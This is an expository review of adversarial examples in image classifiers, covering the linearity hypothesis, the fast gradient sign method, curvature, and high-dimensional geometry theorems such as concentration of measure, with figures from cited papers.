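# Why wide neural networks have adversarial examples: theories and proofs

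## What is an adversarial example, and what must a theory of it explain?

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation that changes a classifier's answer but not the input's true class. The best-known cases are photographs. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a picture that an image classifier labels "whale" and a copy, with a barely visible pattern added, that the same classifier labels "turtle". The classifier was a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from training on labelled examples. Such networks can classify most ordinary photographs correctly and still misclassify nearly all of them once an attacker has adjusted the pixels.

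### Classifiers, budgets and gradients

Most of the theory concerns classification with two classes. An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and its label y is +1 or −1. The classifier computes a real number f(x) and predicts the label from its sign.

An attacker replaces x by x + δ. In an l2-bounded attack, δ may be any vector whose Euclidean length ‖δ‖ is at most a fixed budget ε. Many experiments instead use an l-infinity budget, which caps the change to each coordinate. Researchers can't check the true class of every perturbed input, so in practice they assume that a small ‖δ‖ leaves it unchanged. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, define an adversarial perturbation as any δ that flips the sign of f and has ‖δ‖ much smaller than ‖x‖. The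 ratio ‖δ‖/‖x‖ is the relative perturbation size.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs x for which the classifier is right at every point within distance ε of x. Ordinary or "clean" accuracy is the case ε = 0. Checking every such point is infeasible when inputs have thousands of dimensions, so published figures are either upper bounds on robust accuracy from strong attacks or lower bounds from proofs.

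The input gradient gives an estimate of the distance from x to the boundary between the classes, and the Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on it. The input gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of derivatives of f with respect to the coordinates of x, and it points in the direction in which f increases fastest. If f were exactly linear, the shortest perturbation reaching the boundary would be parallel to the gradient and have length |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖. The Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region. If the region contains the whole ball of radius |f(x)| / Lip(f) around x, no perturbation shorter than that radius can flip the sign of f. For example, suppose f(x) = 2, the gradient at x has length 10 and Lip(f) = 40. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is then 0.2, and the guaranteed safe distance is 0.05.

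With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the gap between the two highest scores, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe networks whose layers are designed to limit the Lipschitz constant, so that a single evaluation of the network also gives a safe distance.

### The network in the theorems

Nearly all the proofs about wide networks start from one formula, the two-layer ReLU network:

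f(x) = (1/√m) · [a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + a₂ max(0, w₂·x) + … + aₘ max(0, wₘ·x)]

Each of the m terms is a neuron, and m is the network's width. Neuron j has a weight vector wⱼ with d entries. It computes the dot product wⱼ·x, replaces a negative result with zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU), and multiplies by an output weight aⱼ.

Before training, the weights are random. Typically, each wⱼ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution and each aⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Because the signs are random, the m terms largely cancel, and their sum grows only like √m. The factor 1/√m therefore keeps f(x) roughly the same size as the network gets wider.

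Training then adjusts the weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the network does on n labelled training examples. Each step holds the inputs fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to move them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input. Some of the theory covers only "lazy" training, in which no neuron's weights move far from their random starting values.

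A network is over-parameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. Write p for the number of parameters. The two-layer network has p = md + m if training adjusts both layers. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits with d = 784 pixels each, a width of 1,000 already gives 785,000 parameters, thirteen for every training image. (One more letter turns up later: k, for the number of clusters into which the data fall.)

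### One result on two scales

Bubeck and colleagues take inputs of length √d and find that a perturbation of length about 1 flips the sign of a random network. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) takes inputs of length 1 and reports a perturbation of order 1/√d for networks after lazy training. The second figure is smaller only because the inputs are shorter. Relative to input length, both perturbations are of order 1/√d.

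Dividing every input by √d and multiplying every weight vector by √d converts one description into the other. Every dot product wⱼ·x stays the same, so f takes the same values. For d = 10,000, the two descriptions of a random network are as follows, up to constant factors.

| Quantity | Inputs of length √d | Inputs of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | 100 | 1 |
| Length of a weight vector | about 1 | about 100 |
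| Length of the input gradient | about 1 | about 100 |
| Perturbation that flips the sign | about 1 | about 0.01 |
| Relative perturbation size | about 1% | about 1% |

Inputs of length √d have coordinates of size around 1, which is natural for pixels, while inputs of length 1 keep the formulas short. A Lipschitz constant or perturbation budget is nearly meaningless without the input scale, so it is better to compare perturbation sizes relative to the length of the input.

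Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, point out that two inputs on a sphere of radius √d are never more than a constant times √d apart. If a classifier gives both answers somewhere in the data, a perturbation of that order can therefore always change its answer, by turning one input into another that gets the opposite answer. At best, then, the perturbation needed stays a constant fraction of the input's norm as d grows. In the theorems, a classifier is fragile when that fraction shrinks towards zero.

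### The observations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) opened the subject with the experiments in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. A standard numerical optimiser, L-BFGS, found such changes reliably. On large photographs, the altered images looked the same as the originals to the eye.

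On MNIST, their smallest fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, misclassified 1.64% of test digits. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. The Euclidean length of this distortion is 0.058 × √784, or about 1.6. A typical digit has a length of a little over 9, so the relative size is about 0.18. This is small but not tiny, and the effect turns out to be milder on MNIST than on other datasets. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard later measured the average relative perturbation for two networks on each of three datasets. They used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps to where a linear approximation of f would cross zero.

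| Dataset | d | 1/√d | Average relative perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 3.6% | 11% and 20% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 3,072 | 1.8% | 2.3% and 3.0% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | about 150,000 | 0.26% | 0.19% and 0.27% |

The measured sizes for the two photographic datasets are close to 1/√d, the order that the theorems give. Three datasets do not establish a law, especially when they differ in much besides their dimension, but the first thing a theory has to explain is why the relative change needed gets smaller as images get larger.

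Finding these perturbations takes little computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the first evidence that a single step computed from the input gradient fools many kinds of network. DeepFool, which searches for a much shorter perturbation, usually needs fewer than three steps.

Random noise, on the other hand, almost never produces an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel to the MNIST digits. This noise is longer than the adversarial perturbation, yet the 100-neuron network made no errors on the images tested. At 0.3, where the noise is nearly as long as the digit itself, the network misclassified 5%. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that, for inputs with d dimensions, noise in a random direction must be about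 √d times longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the classification, provided the boundary between the classes is flat enough near the input. This is because random noise has only about 1/√d of its length along the direction of that smallest perturbation. The result also covers an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times longer than the smallest one.

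*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that adding one fixed vector can fool a network on most images. The algorithm builds this vector by going through 10,000 training images. Whenever the current vector fails on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest change that moves that image across the decision boundary, then shortens the total if it exceeds 4% of the average image length. For six well-known ImageNet networks, the resulting vectors changed the labels of between 82% and 90% of the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used. These rates include images that the network had already misclassified. In the one network where random vectors of the same length were tested, they changed about 10% of the labels. The paper estimates that random noise would need a length of about 40% of the image's to fool the classifier on a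 typical photograph.

The authors computed the direction of the shortest route to the boundary for each of many images, and found that these directions lie mostly in a subspace of far fewer than d dimensions. A random vector from a 100-dimensional version of that subspace, at the same 4%, fooled the network on 38% of new images. The weak directions at different images are therefore related, which helps explain why one vector works for so many of them. An explanation that treats each image in isolation misses this relationship.

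Perturbations also transfer from one network to another. The first evidence again comes from Szegedy and colleagues. Digits altered to fool the 100-neuron network also fooled a simple linear classifier 21.1% of the time, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the classifier also erred on 18.3% of digits with random noise. Comparisons between accurate networks give stronger evidence. Digits altered to fool a network with 200 neurons per layer fooled the 100-neuron network 20.3% of the time, while random noise never did. Digits altered to fool the 100-neuron network fooled the larger network only 6.6% of the time.

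In their most informative experiment, they split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other. They then made adversarial digits against one of the first two networks and enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, a relative size of about 0.3. These digits fooled the other network trained on the same half 98% of the time and the network trained on the other half 43% of the time. Noise of the same size caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits. Universal perturbations transfer too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a perturbation made for VGG-19, with its l-infinity norm bounded, changed more than half the labels given by each of the five other architectures.

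### How robust are image classifiers now?

Defences have made classifiers of small images more robust, but somewhat less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 20 defended CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench at an l2 budget of 0.5, which is under 2% of the length of a typical image. Under a standard battery of four attacks, the models average 76.36% accuracy and the best reaches 87.28%. That best model scores 95.51% on clean images, compared with 99.50% for the best undefended classifier in the comparison. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, but work on proven guarantees has progressed since then. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to between one and two billion parameters, and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type at a budget of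 1.

### Data, network or training

A cause could lie in the data, the form of the network, or training. If the classes lie so close together, or fill the space in such a way, that every accurate classifier must have errors near most inputs, then no choice of network or training method will help. A network with random weights has seen no data and had no training, so if small perturbations already flip the sign of its output, the network's form alone is enough to produce the effect. Showing that training is the cause requires showing that some network of the same form classifies the same data and resists perturbation, and that gradient descent ends up at a different one.

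These can all be true together, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. Vardi and colleagues note that trained networks are not random, so what holds for a random network may fail after training. Transfer is hard to explain by the accidental details of one network's weights, since the networks in the split-MNIST experiment had different weights and, in one case, no training images in common. They did share the kind of data, the general form of the network and the training method, so each of these remains a possible cause.

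## Why would a nearly linear function be easy to fool?

Researchers first guessed that adversarial examples arise because neural networks are highly nonlinear. Szegedy and colleagues compared these examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number although a number picked at random is almost never rational. On this view, tiny pockets of error are scattered throughout the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that networks are instead fragile because they are too linear. Engineers favour near-linear components such as the ReLU because they are easy to optimise, but a linear function of many inputs can change a great deal when every input changes a little.

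Adding δ to the input of a linear function f(x) = w·x changes the output by w·δ. If an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, the output changes most when every coordinate moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The output then changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum has one term for each of the d input coordinates, so the total change can be large even when no single pixel changes visibly.

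### The fast gradient sign method

For a network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced w with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which takes one backward pass to compute. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each entry of the input by ε times the sign of the corresponding gradient entry. This is the most damaging perturbation of at most ε per entry for a two-class linear classifier, but it works on a network only if the loss stays reasonably close to its tangent over the whole step.

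| Classifier and data | ε per pixel | Error rate under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% (1.6% on clean digits) |
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% |

Softmax regression is a linear classifier for more than two classes, and a maxout network is built from units that output the largest of several linear functions. The perturbation allowed on MNIST was large, since changing each of 784 pixels by 0.25 gives it a Euclidean length of 7, about three quarters of the length of a typical digit. On a large photograph, the same method changed a network's classification with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record.

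Goodfellow and colleagues also trained their maxout network on FGSM examples, generating new ones as the network changed. This "adversarial training" cut the network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size per pixel left the error rate at 86% to 90%. Bubeck and colleagues note that attacks with several gradient steps still fool networks trained against the one-step attack.

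The hypothesis also offers a reason for transfer. If f is nearly linear, any perturbation with a large enough component along the gradient will fool it, so adversarial examples fill broad regions. Networks trained on the same task would also learn similar weights. When the maxout network and softmax regression both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a stored point, the figure was 54.3%.

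### The distance to a flat boundary

The gradient of f(x) = w·x is w, so the l2 distance from x to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖. Since w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x, this distance relative to ‖x‖ is |cos θ|.

Now let w point in a random direction. The squared cosines of the angles between x and any d perpendicular axes add up to 1. All directions are equally likely for w, so the average of cos²θ is exactly 1/d, and |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d. The distance to the boundary is therefore about ‖x‖/√d.

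A random perturbation is also nearly perpendicular to w, so it must be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues proved this gap for nearly flat boundaries. The last column below compares the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary with a random one of the same length.

| Input | d | Shortest perturbation, relative to input | Effect of a random one, as a share of the change needed |
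|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 3.6% | 1/28 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 1.8% | 1/55 |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 0.26% | 1/388 |

To flip the sign, random noise would have to be about as long as the input itself.

For an l-infinity budget, the perturbation changes the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 0.8 ε√d ‖w‖ for Gaussian weights. Setting this equal to |w·x| gives an ε of about 1.25/√d times the root-mean-square pixel value, which is the same scaling.

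The DeepFool measurements for photographs are close to these figures, but on MNIST, fooling the networks took perturbations three to six times longer than fooling a random linear function would.

The calculation assumes that f is nearly linear between the input and the decision boundary, and that its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the input. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, point out that f needs to be nearly linear only along the gradient, and they prove that it is for networks with random weights. Either assumption could fail after training.

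### When a linear classifier is robust

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) disputed the second assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues had shown that w·δ grows with the number of pixels, d, but w·x can grow just as fast, in which case the ratio of w·δ to w·x stays the same. How fast w·x grows depends on w. If w is random, the terms of w·x mostly cancel and the sum grows only like √d. If w resembles the difference between the classes, the terms reinforce one another and the sum grows like d.

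Their test used MNIST 3s and 7s at the original 28 × 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 × 200. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which is trained to separate the classes by a wide margin. Misclassifying 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The length of the images also grows by a factor of about seven, so the relative size of the perturbation hardly changed, at around half the length of a digit. The weight vector looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, and the perturbations were easy to see. This effect is much weaker than the one in networks that classify photographs, where invisible changes are enough, so logistic regression on MNIST is poor evidence for the linear explanation.

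They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class gives almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. The smallest change that takes an image to the classifier's boundary turns the right half grey, which anyone would call halfway between the classes. Its length is about 35, which is 87% of the length of a typical black-sided image and 43% of the length of a typical white-sided one. For a random linear function with the same 10,000 inputs, the smallest change would be 1% of the image's length.

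A linear classifier in high dimension is therefore easy to fool only if its weight vector w is also badly aligned with the line joining the averages of the two classes. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, the distance from either average to the boundary is proportional to cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and that line. At φ = 80° the distance is 17% of its maximum, and at 89° it is under 2%. Such a classifier can still be accurate if the data hardly vary in the direction towards which w has tilted, which is the idea behind "boundary tilting".

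### Gradients before and after training

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) traced the bad alignment to how networks are initialised. Standard initialisation draws a neuron's weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. For a single neuron attached to d pixels, the size of each weight is about 1/√d, and the length of the gradient is about 1 whatever d is. A perturbation that moves every pixel by ε has length ε√d, so its greatest effect on the output grows in proportion to √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they held the size of each weight fixed.

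They prove that the same scaling holds for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture. Adding layers and connections creates more paths from a pixel to the output, but the smaller initial weights exactly offset this increase. Starting with even smaller weights would not solve the problem, because the signal would die out in a deep network.

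Training could remove this dependence on input dimension. To test this, CIFAR-10 images were enlarged from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters were trained at each size. Accuracy did not depend on image size. But the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient, which determines the damage from an l-infinity attack, still grew like √d, where d is the input dimension, and vulnerability grew with it. Adversarial training weakened the trend and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

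Gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, by a margin that grew like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks may revert to something like their initial behaviour away from the training points. If so, theorems about random networks are more relevant to trained ones than one would expect.

### Does resolution matter by itself?

Enlarging images by copying pixels adds no information and can't make the task harder. If each pixel becomes a b × b block, a classifier can average every block back into one pixel and then apply a classifier for the small images. The enlarged image is b times as long as the original, and averaging shrinks any perturbation by a factor of at least b, so the perturbation is no larger relative to the image after averaging than before. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a result of this kind for enlarged MNIST digits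 and attributes the greater vulnerability of ordinary classifiers at larger sizes to weak training. With adversarial training, vulnerability followed the theory. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise found that, with adversarial training, the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was the same at every image size.

A photograph taken at higher resolution contains new detail, unlike one that has only been enlarged. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks on them, using four architectures, three datasets and several defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 and 400 pixels a side, this figure for the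 most robust network at each size fell about sixfold on photographs of food and more than twentyfold on a task of identifying which AI system had generated an image.

These are squared distances, so the relative lengths fall by factors of about 2.4 and 4.8, while 1/√d would fall by a factor of 6.25. For undefended networks, the factors varied more widely, from about 2.5 to 11 across the same two tasks. The relative distance therefore falls consistently, but not at the exact 1/√d rate. Whether the data or the architectures cause this discrepancy remains open.

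*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) reports that networks trained to tell dogs from churches became more vulnerable as image resolution rose from 64 to 320 pixels, although the estimated number of dimensions in which the images really varied stayed the same. Higher resolution seems to add mostly directions in which the images don't vary. A classifier can ignore those directions, but ordinary training evidently doesn't make it do so.

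### Is a trained network nearly linear?

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear on each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every region along a straight line, described in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. They ran it on the lines from test images to their FGSM versions. These lines crossed many regions, usually more than lines of the same length in random directions. The gradient along the lines differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. They conclude that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

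That claim is a little too strong. The argument only needs the slope to stay about the same along the path from an image to its adversarial version. Many small bends along the path can average out, and the gradient can change a lot in directions perpendicular to the path without affecting that slope. But the result does rule out the simple picture in which both images lie on the same linear piece of the function.

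Comparing one-step and many-step attacks gives stronger evidence, because extra steps would gain nothing on a linear function. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255 per pixel, roughly 3% of a typical image's length as a vector. The network's accuracy fell to 38.0% under FGSM, which takes one step, and to 0.2% under an attack with 20 small gradient steps. After they trained the network further on adversarial examples, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under the 20-step attack, so the more robust network behaved more like a linear function.

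They found direct support for this by estimating the curvature of the loss (how fast its gradient changes as the input moves) around 100 test images. The curvature dropped sharply after the extra training. Sotoudeh and Thakur likewise found up to five times fewer linear pieces near test images in robustly trained networks.

A second-order approximation shows why curvature hurts. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the answer, g the gradient of the loss, and ν the greatest curvature in any direction. The shortest successful perturbation then has length at least

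(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

As ν approaches zero, the bound approaches c/‖g‖, the linear distance. If c and ‖g‖ are both 1, the bound falls from 1 at zero curvature to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.25 at ν = 24. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In the CIFAR-10 network, the cosine between those two directions averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

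A steep gradient puts the decision boundary close to an input, and curvature can bring it closer still. Excessive linearity is therefore the wrong explanation for adversarial examples in trained networks. A robust network needs a gradient that is small at each input and stays small around it.

How much each factor matters seems to depend on how large a change to the image is allowed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1% of an image's length, and found that the size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly. For changes this small, penalising large gradients during training worked as well as adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed larger changes, which leave more room for the gradient to vary between the original image and the altered one.

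Low curvature could still be a by-product of robust training. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples and penalised curvature directly. At a budget of 8/255, twice the earlier one, the 20-step attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.0%. Accuracy under the same attack was 36.3% with the penalty and 43.7% with full adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2% with the penalty and to 79.4% with adversarial training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that replacing the ReLU with functions of lower curvature largely prevents the loss of robustness on new images that often sets in late in adversarial training. Lower curvature is therefore probably a cause of robustness. It is harder to say how much of the gain is due to curvature alone, because a penalty on changes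 in the gradient may also make the gradient smaller.

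## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Steep gradients and strong curvature are properties of particular networks, and a better network might lack them. In 2018, several groups of researchers asked whether any classifier could be robust. They proved that, for some kinds of data, if a classifier makes even a few errors, almost every input is close to one that it misclassifies. Their proofs use the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and require no assumptions about neural networks. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but it is doubtful whether photographs are the kind of data the proofs cover.

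### Nearly every point is close to a large set

The inputs of length 1 in d dimensions form a sphere. When d is large, a random input is nearly perpendicular to any fixed axis, so most of the sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one puts the poles. The points within 0.02 of the plane of the equator make up 2% of the surface when d = 3, as on an ordinary globe, and about 95% when d = 10,000.

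Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of this sphere. The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere implies that the fewest inputs lie within any given distance of an error when the errors form a single round cap around one pole. When d = 10,000, each coordinate roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.01. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the cap starts only 0.0233 above the equator. The whole northern hemisphere, half of all inputs, is therefore within about 0.023 of an error. Extending this region 0.0233 south of the equator covers 99% of inputs, and a perturbation of at most 4.7% of the input's length moves any of them to an error.

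In general, for an error rate μ, all but a share γ of the inputs lie within about

‖x‖ · (q(μ) + q(γ)) / √d

of an error, where q(s) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability s. The distance is of order ‖x‖/√d, as it is for a random linear function. Greater accuracy helps only slowly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises q(μ) from 2.33 to 4.75, which merely doubles the median distance.

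Mathematicians call this property isoperimetry, or concentration of measure: almost all of the space lies close to any set of substantial probability. (It returns later as an assumption in the "law of robustness", a theorem about how many parameters it takes to fit noisy data smoothly.)

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, introduces a task whose data are spread evenly over two spheres in 500 dimensions. Half the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere an input is on. Measuring the input's length solves the task perfectly.

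They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with gradient steps, moving each point back to its own sphere after every step so its true class could not change. For points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, or 18% of the input's length. Two random points on that sphere are about 1.4 apart. When they repeated the procedure in 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors.

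The paper reports an error rate below one in ten million for this network. At that rate, the bound allows an average distance of up to about 0.23, so the network did somewhat worse than the geometry requires.

They then trained 60 more networks to compare with the bound, four for each combination of three architectures and five amounts of training data, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. The largest architecture had eight layers and 29 million parameters. At several moments during training, they estimated the error rate from a million points and the average distance to an error by attacking 100 points. The average distance was always close to the maximum that the error rate permits, so on this task such networks can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, which made too few errors for their error rates to be estimated.

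One of the three architectures helps explain why training leaves errors on such an easy task. It squares the output of its hidden units instead of applying a ReLU, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. The network classifies every point correctly if and only if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. Training found such a solution when it had unlimited data, but with a million training points it left well over half the coefficients outside this range. The estimated error rate was still 10⁻¹¹ or less, because coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out on a typical point. An attacker can undo the cancellation by moving the point towards the axes whose coefficients are outside the range.

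Even when training started from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

### Theorems for other kinds of data

Three more papers from 2018 extended the argument. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* deals with classes spread over a sphere or a cube. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi) covers images from a smooth generator. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody) covers every space in which measure concentrates.

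| Work | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | Relative perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* | No class is too dense anywhere | Gives the class at most half of the space | Order 1/√d |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth function turns Gaussian vectors into images | Gives no class more than half of the images | Order 1/√(length of the Gaussian vector's list of entries) |
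| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Has a fixed positive error rate | Order 1/√d |

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove in two steps that almost every point lies near an error, given two assumptions. The classifier must err on more than 1% of points, and for any set covering half the space, all but 1% of points must lie within distance b of that set. If half the space were farther than b from every error, all but 1% of points would lie within b of that half. Those points would include an error, because more than 1% of points are errors, and this is a contradiction. So more than half of all points lie within b of an error. All but 1% of points lie within b of those points, and hence within 2b of an error. For the sphere, the cube and Gaussian data in d dimensions, b shrinks like 1/√d relative to the length of the input. When the coordinates are independent and distance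 is the number of coordinates changed, an attacker needs to change only about √d of them.

The theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* applies even to a classifier that makes no errors. If the classifier gives a class at most half of the sphere, then the other answers cover at least half, and almost every point is a short step from one of them. The class can escape only by packing its probability into the few points that remain. Let V be its greatest density divided by the uniform density. A random input from the class is misclassified, or has a different answer within distance ε, with probability at least

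1 − 0.63 · V · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this is 99.8% if V is 1,000. If V is a million, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

A classifier can change its answer near an input without making a mistake. If the true classes are the two halves of the sphere, almost every input is close to the boundary between them, and a perfect classifier changes its answer exactly at that boundary. In that case the theorem shows only that the classes lie close together.

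Fawzi and colleagues start from a Gaussian vector, with 100 entries in their experiments, and a function that turns it into an image. If the function stretches distances by at most a factor L, at least 83% of images are within distance 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. With L = 1 and images of typical length 10, the change is 20% of the image's length. The relative size of the change depends on the number of entries in the Gaussian vector, not the number of pixels. The argument also helps explain why adversarial examples can transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on few images, most images have a single perturbation that changes both answers.

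They compared this bound with real networks by measuring how large a perturbation must be to change the classification of a quarter of the images. For photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36% of an image's norm, while 0.4% to 1.4% was enough to fool three trained networks. For CIFAR-10, the bound was 10%, while about 0.02% was enough for two ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The networks were thus 25 to 500 times more fragile than the theorem requires. The authors believe the bound is loose, but a gap this large could also have other causes.

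### Errors under random noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to a single image and studied what the error rate on the noisy copies implies about nearby errors. Their argument needs no assumption about natural images because the randomness comes from the added noise.

If the decision boundary is flat and noise with standard deviation σ per pixel causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error is at distance σ · q(μ) from the image. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.1, the noise has a length of about 5.5, roughly a fifth of the image's length. If this noise causes errors 1% of the time, there is an adversarial example at distance 0.23, which is less than 1% of the image's length and about 24 times closer to the image than the noisy images are.

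Ford and colleagues tested this relationship on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that causes a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error that a gradient attack could find. For most images, this distance was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

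The isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian data gives a similar result for a boundary of any shape. The median distance from a noisy copy of an image to the nearest error is at most σ · q(μ), and it equals that limit when the errors fill one side of a flat boundary. Five networks came close to the limit, so they could move errors much farther from noisy images only by making fewer errors. The theorem does not cover the clean image at the centre of the noise, so only the experiments support the link between error rate and distance for clean images.

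Noise predicts adversarial examples in this way only when it is very long. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried shorter noise. They first attacked each image with a gradient method. For each image where the attack fooled the classifier, they tried 2,000 random perturbations, each at most 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the adversarial one. The last three columns give the share of those images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations also fooled the classifier.

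| Test images | Fooled by the attack | Noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

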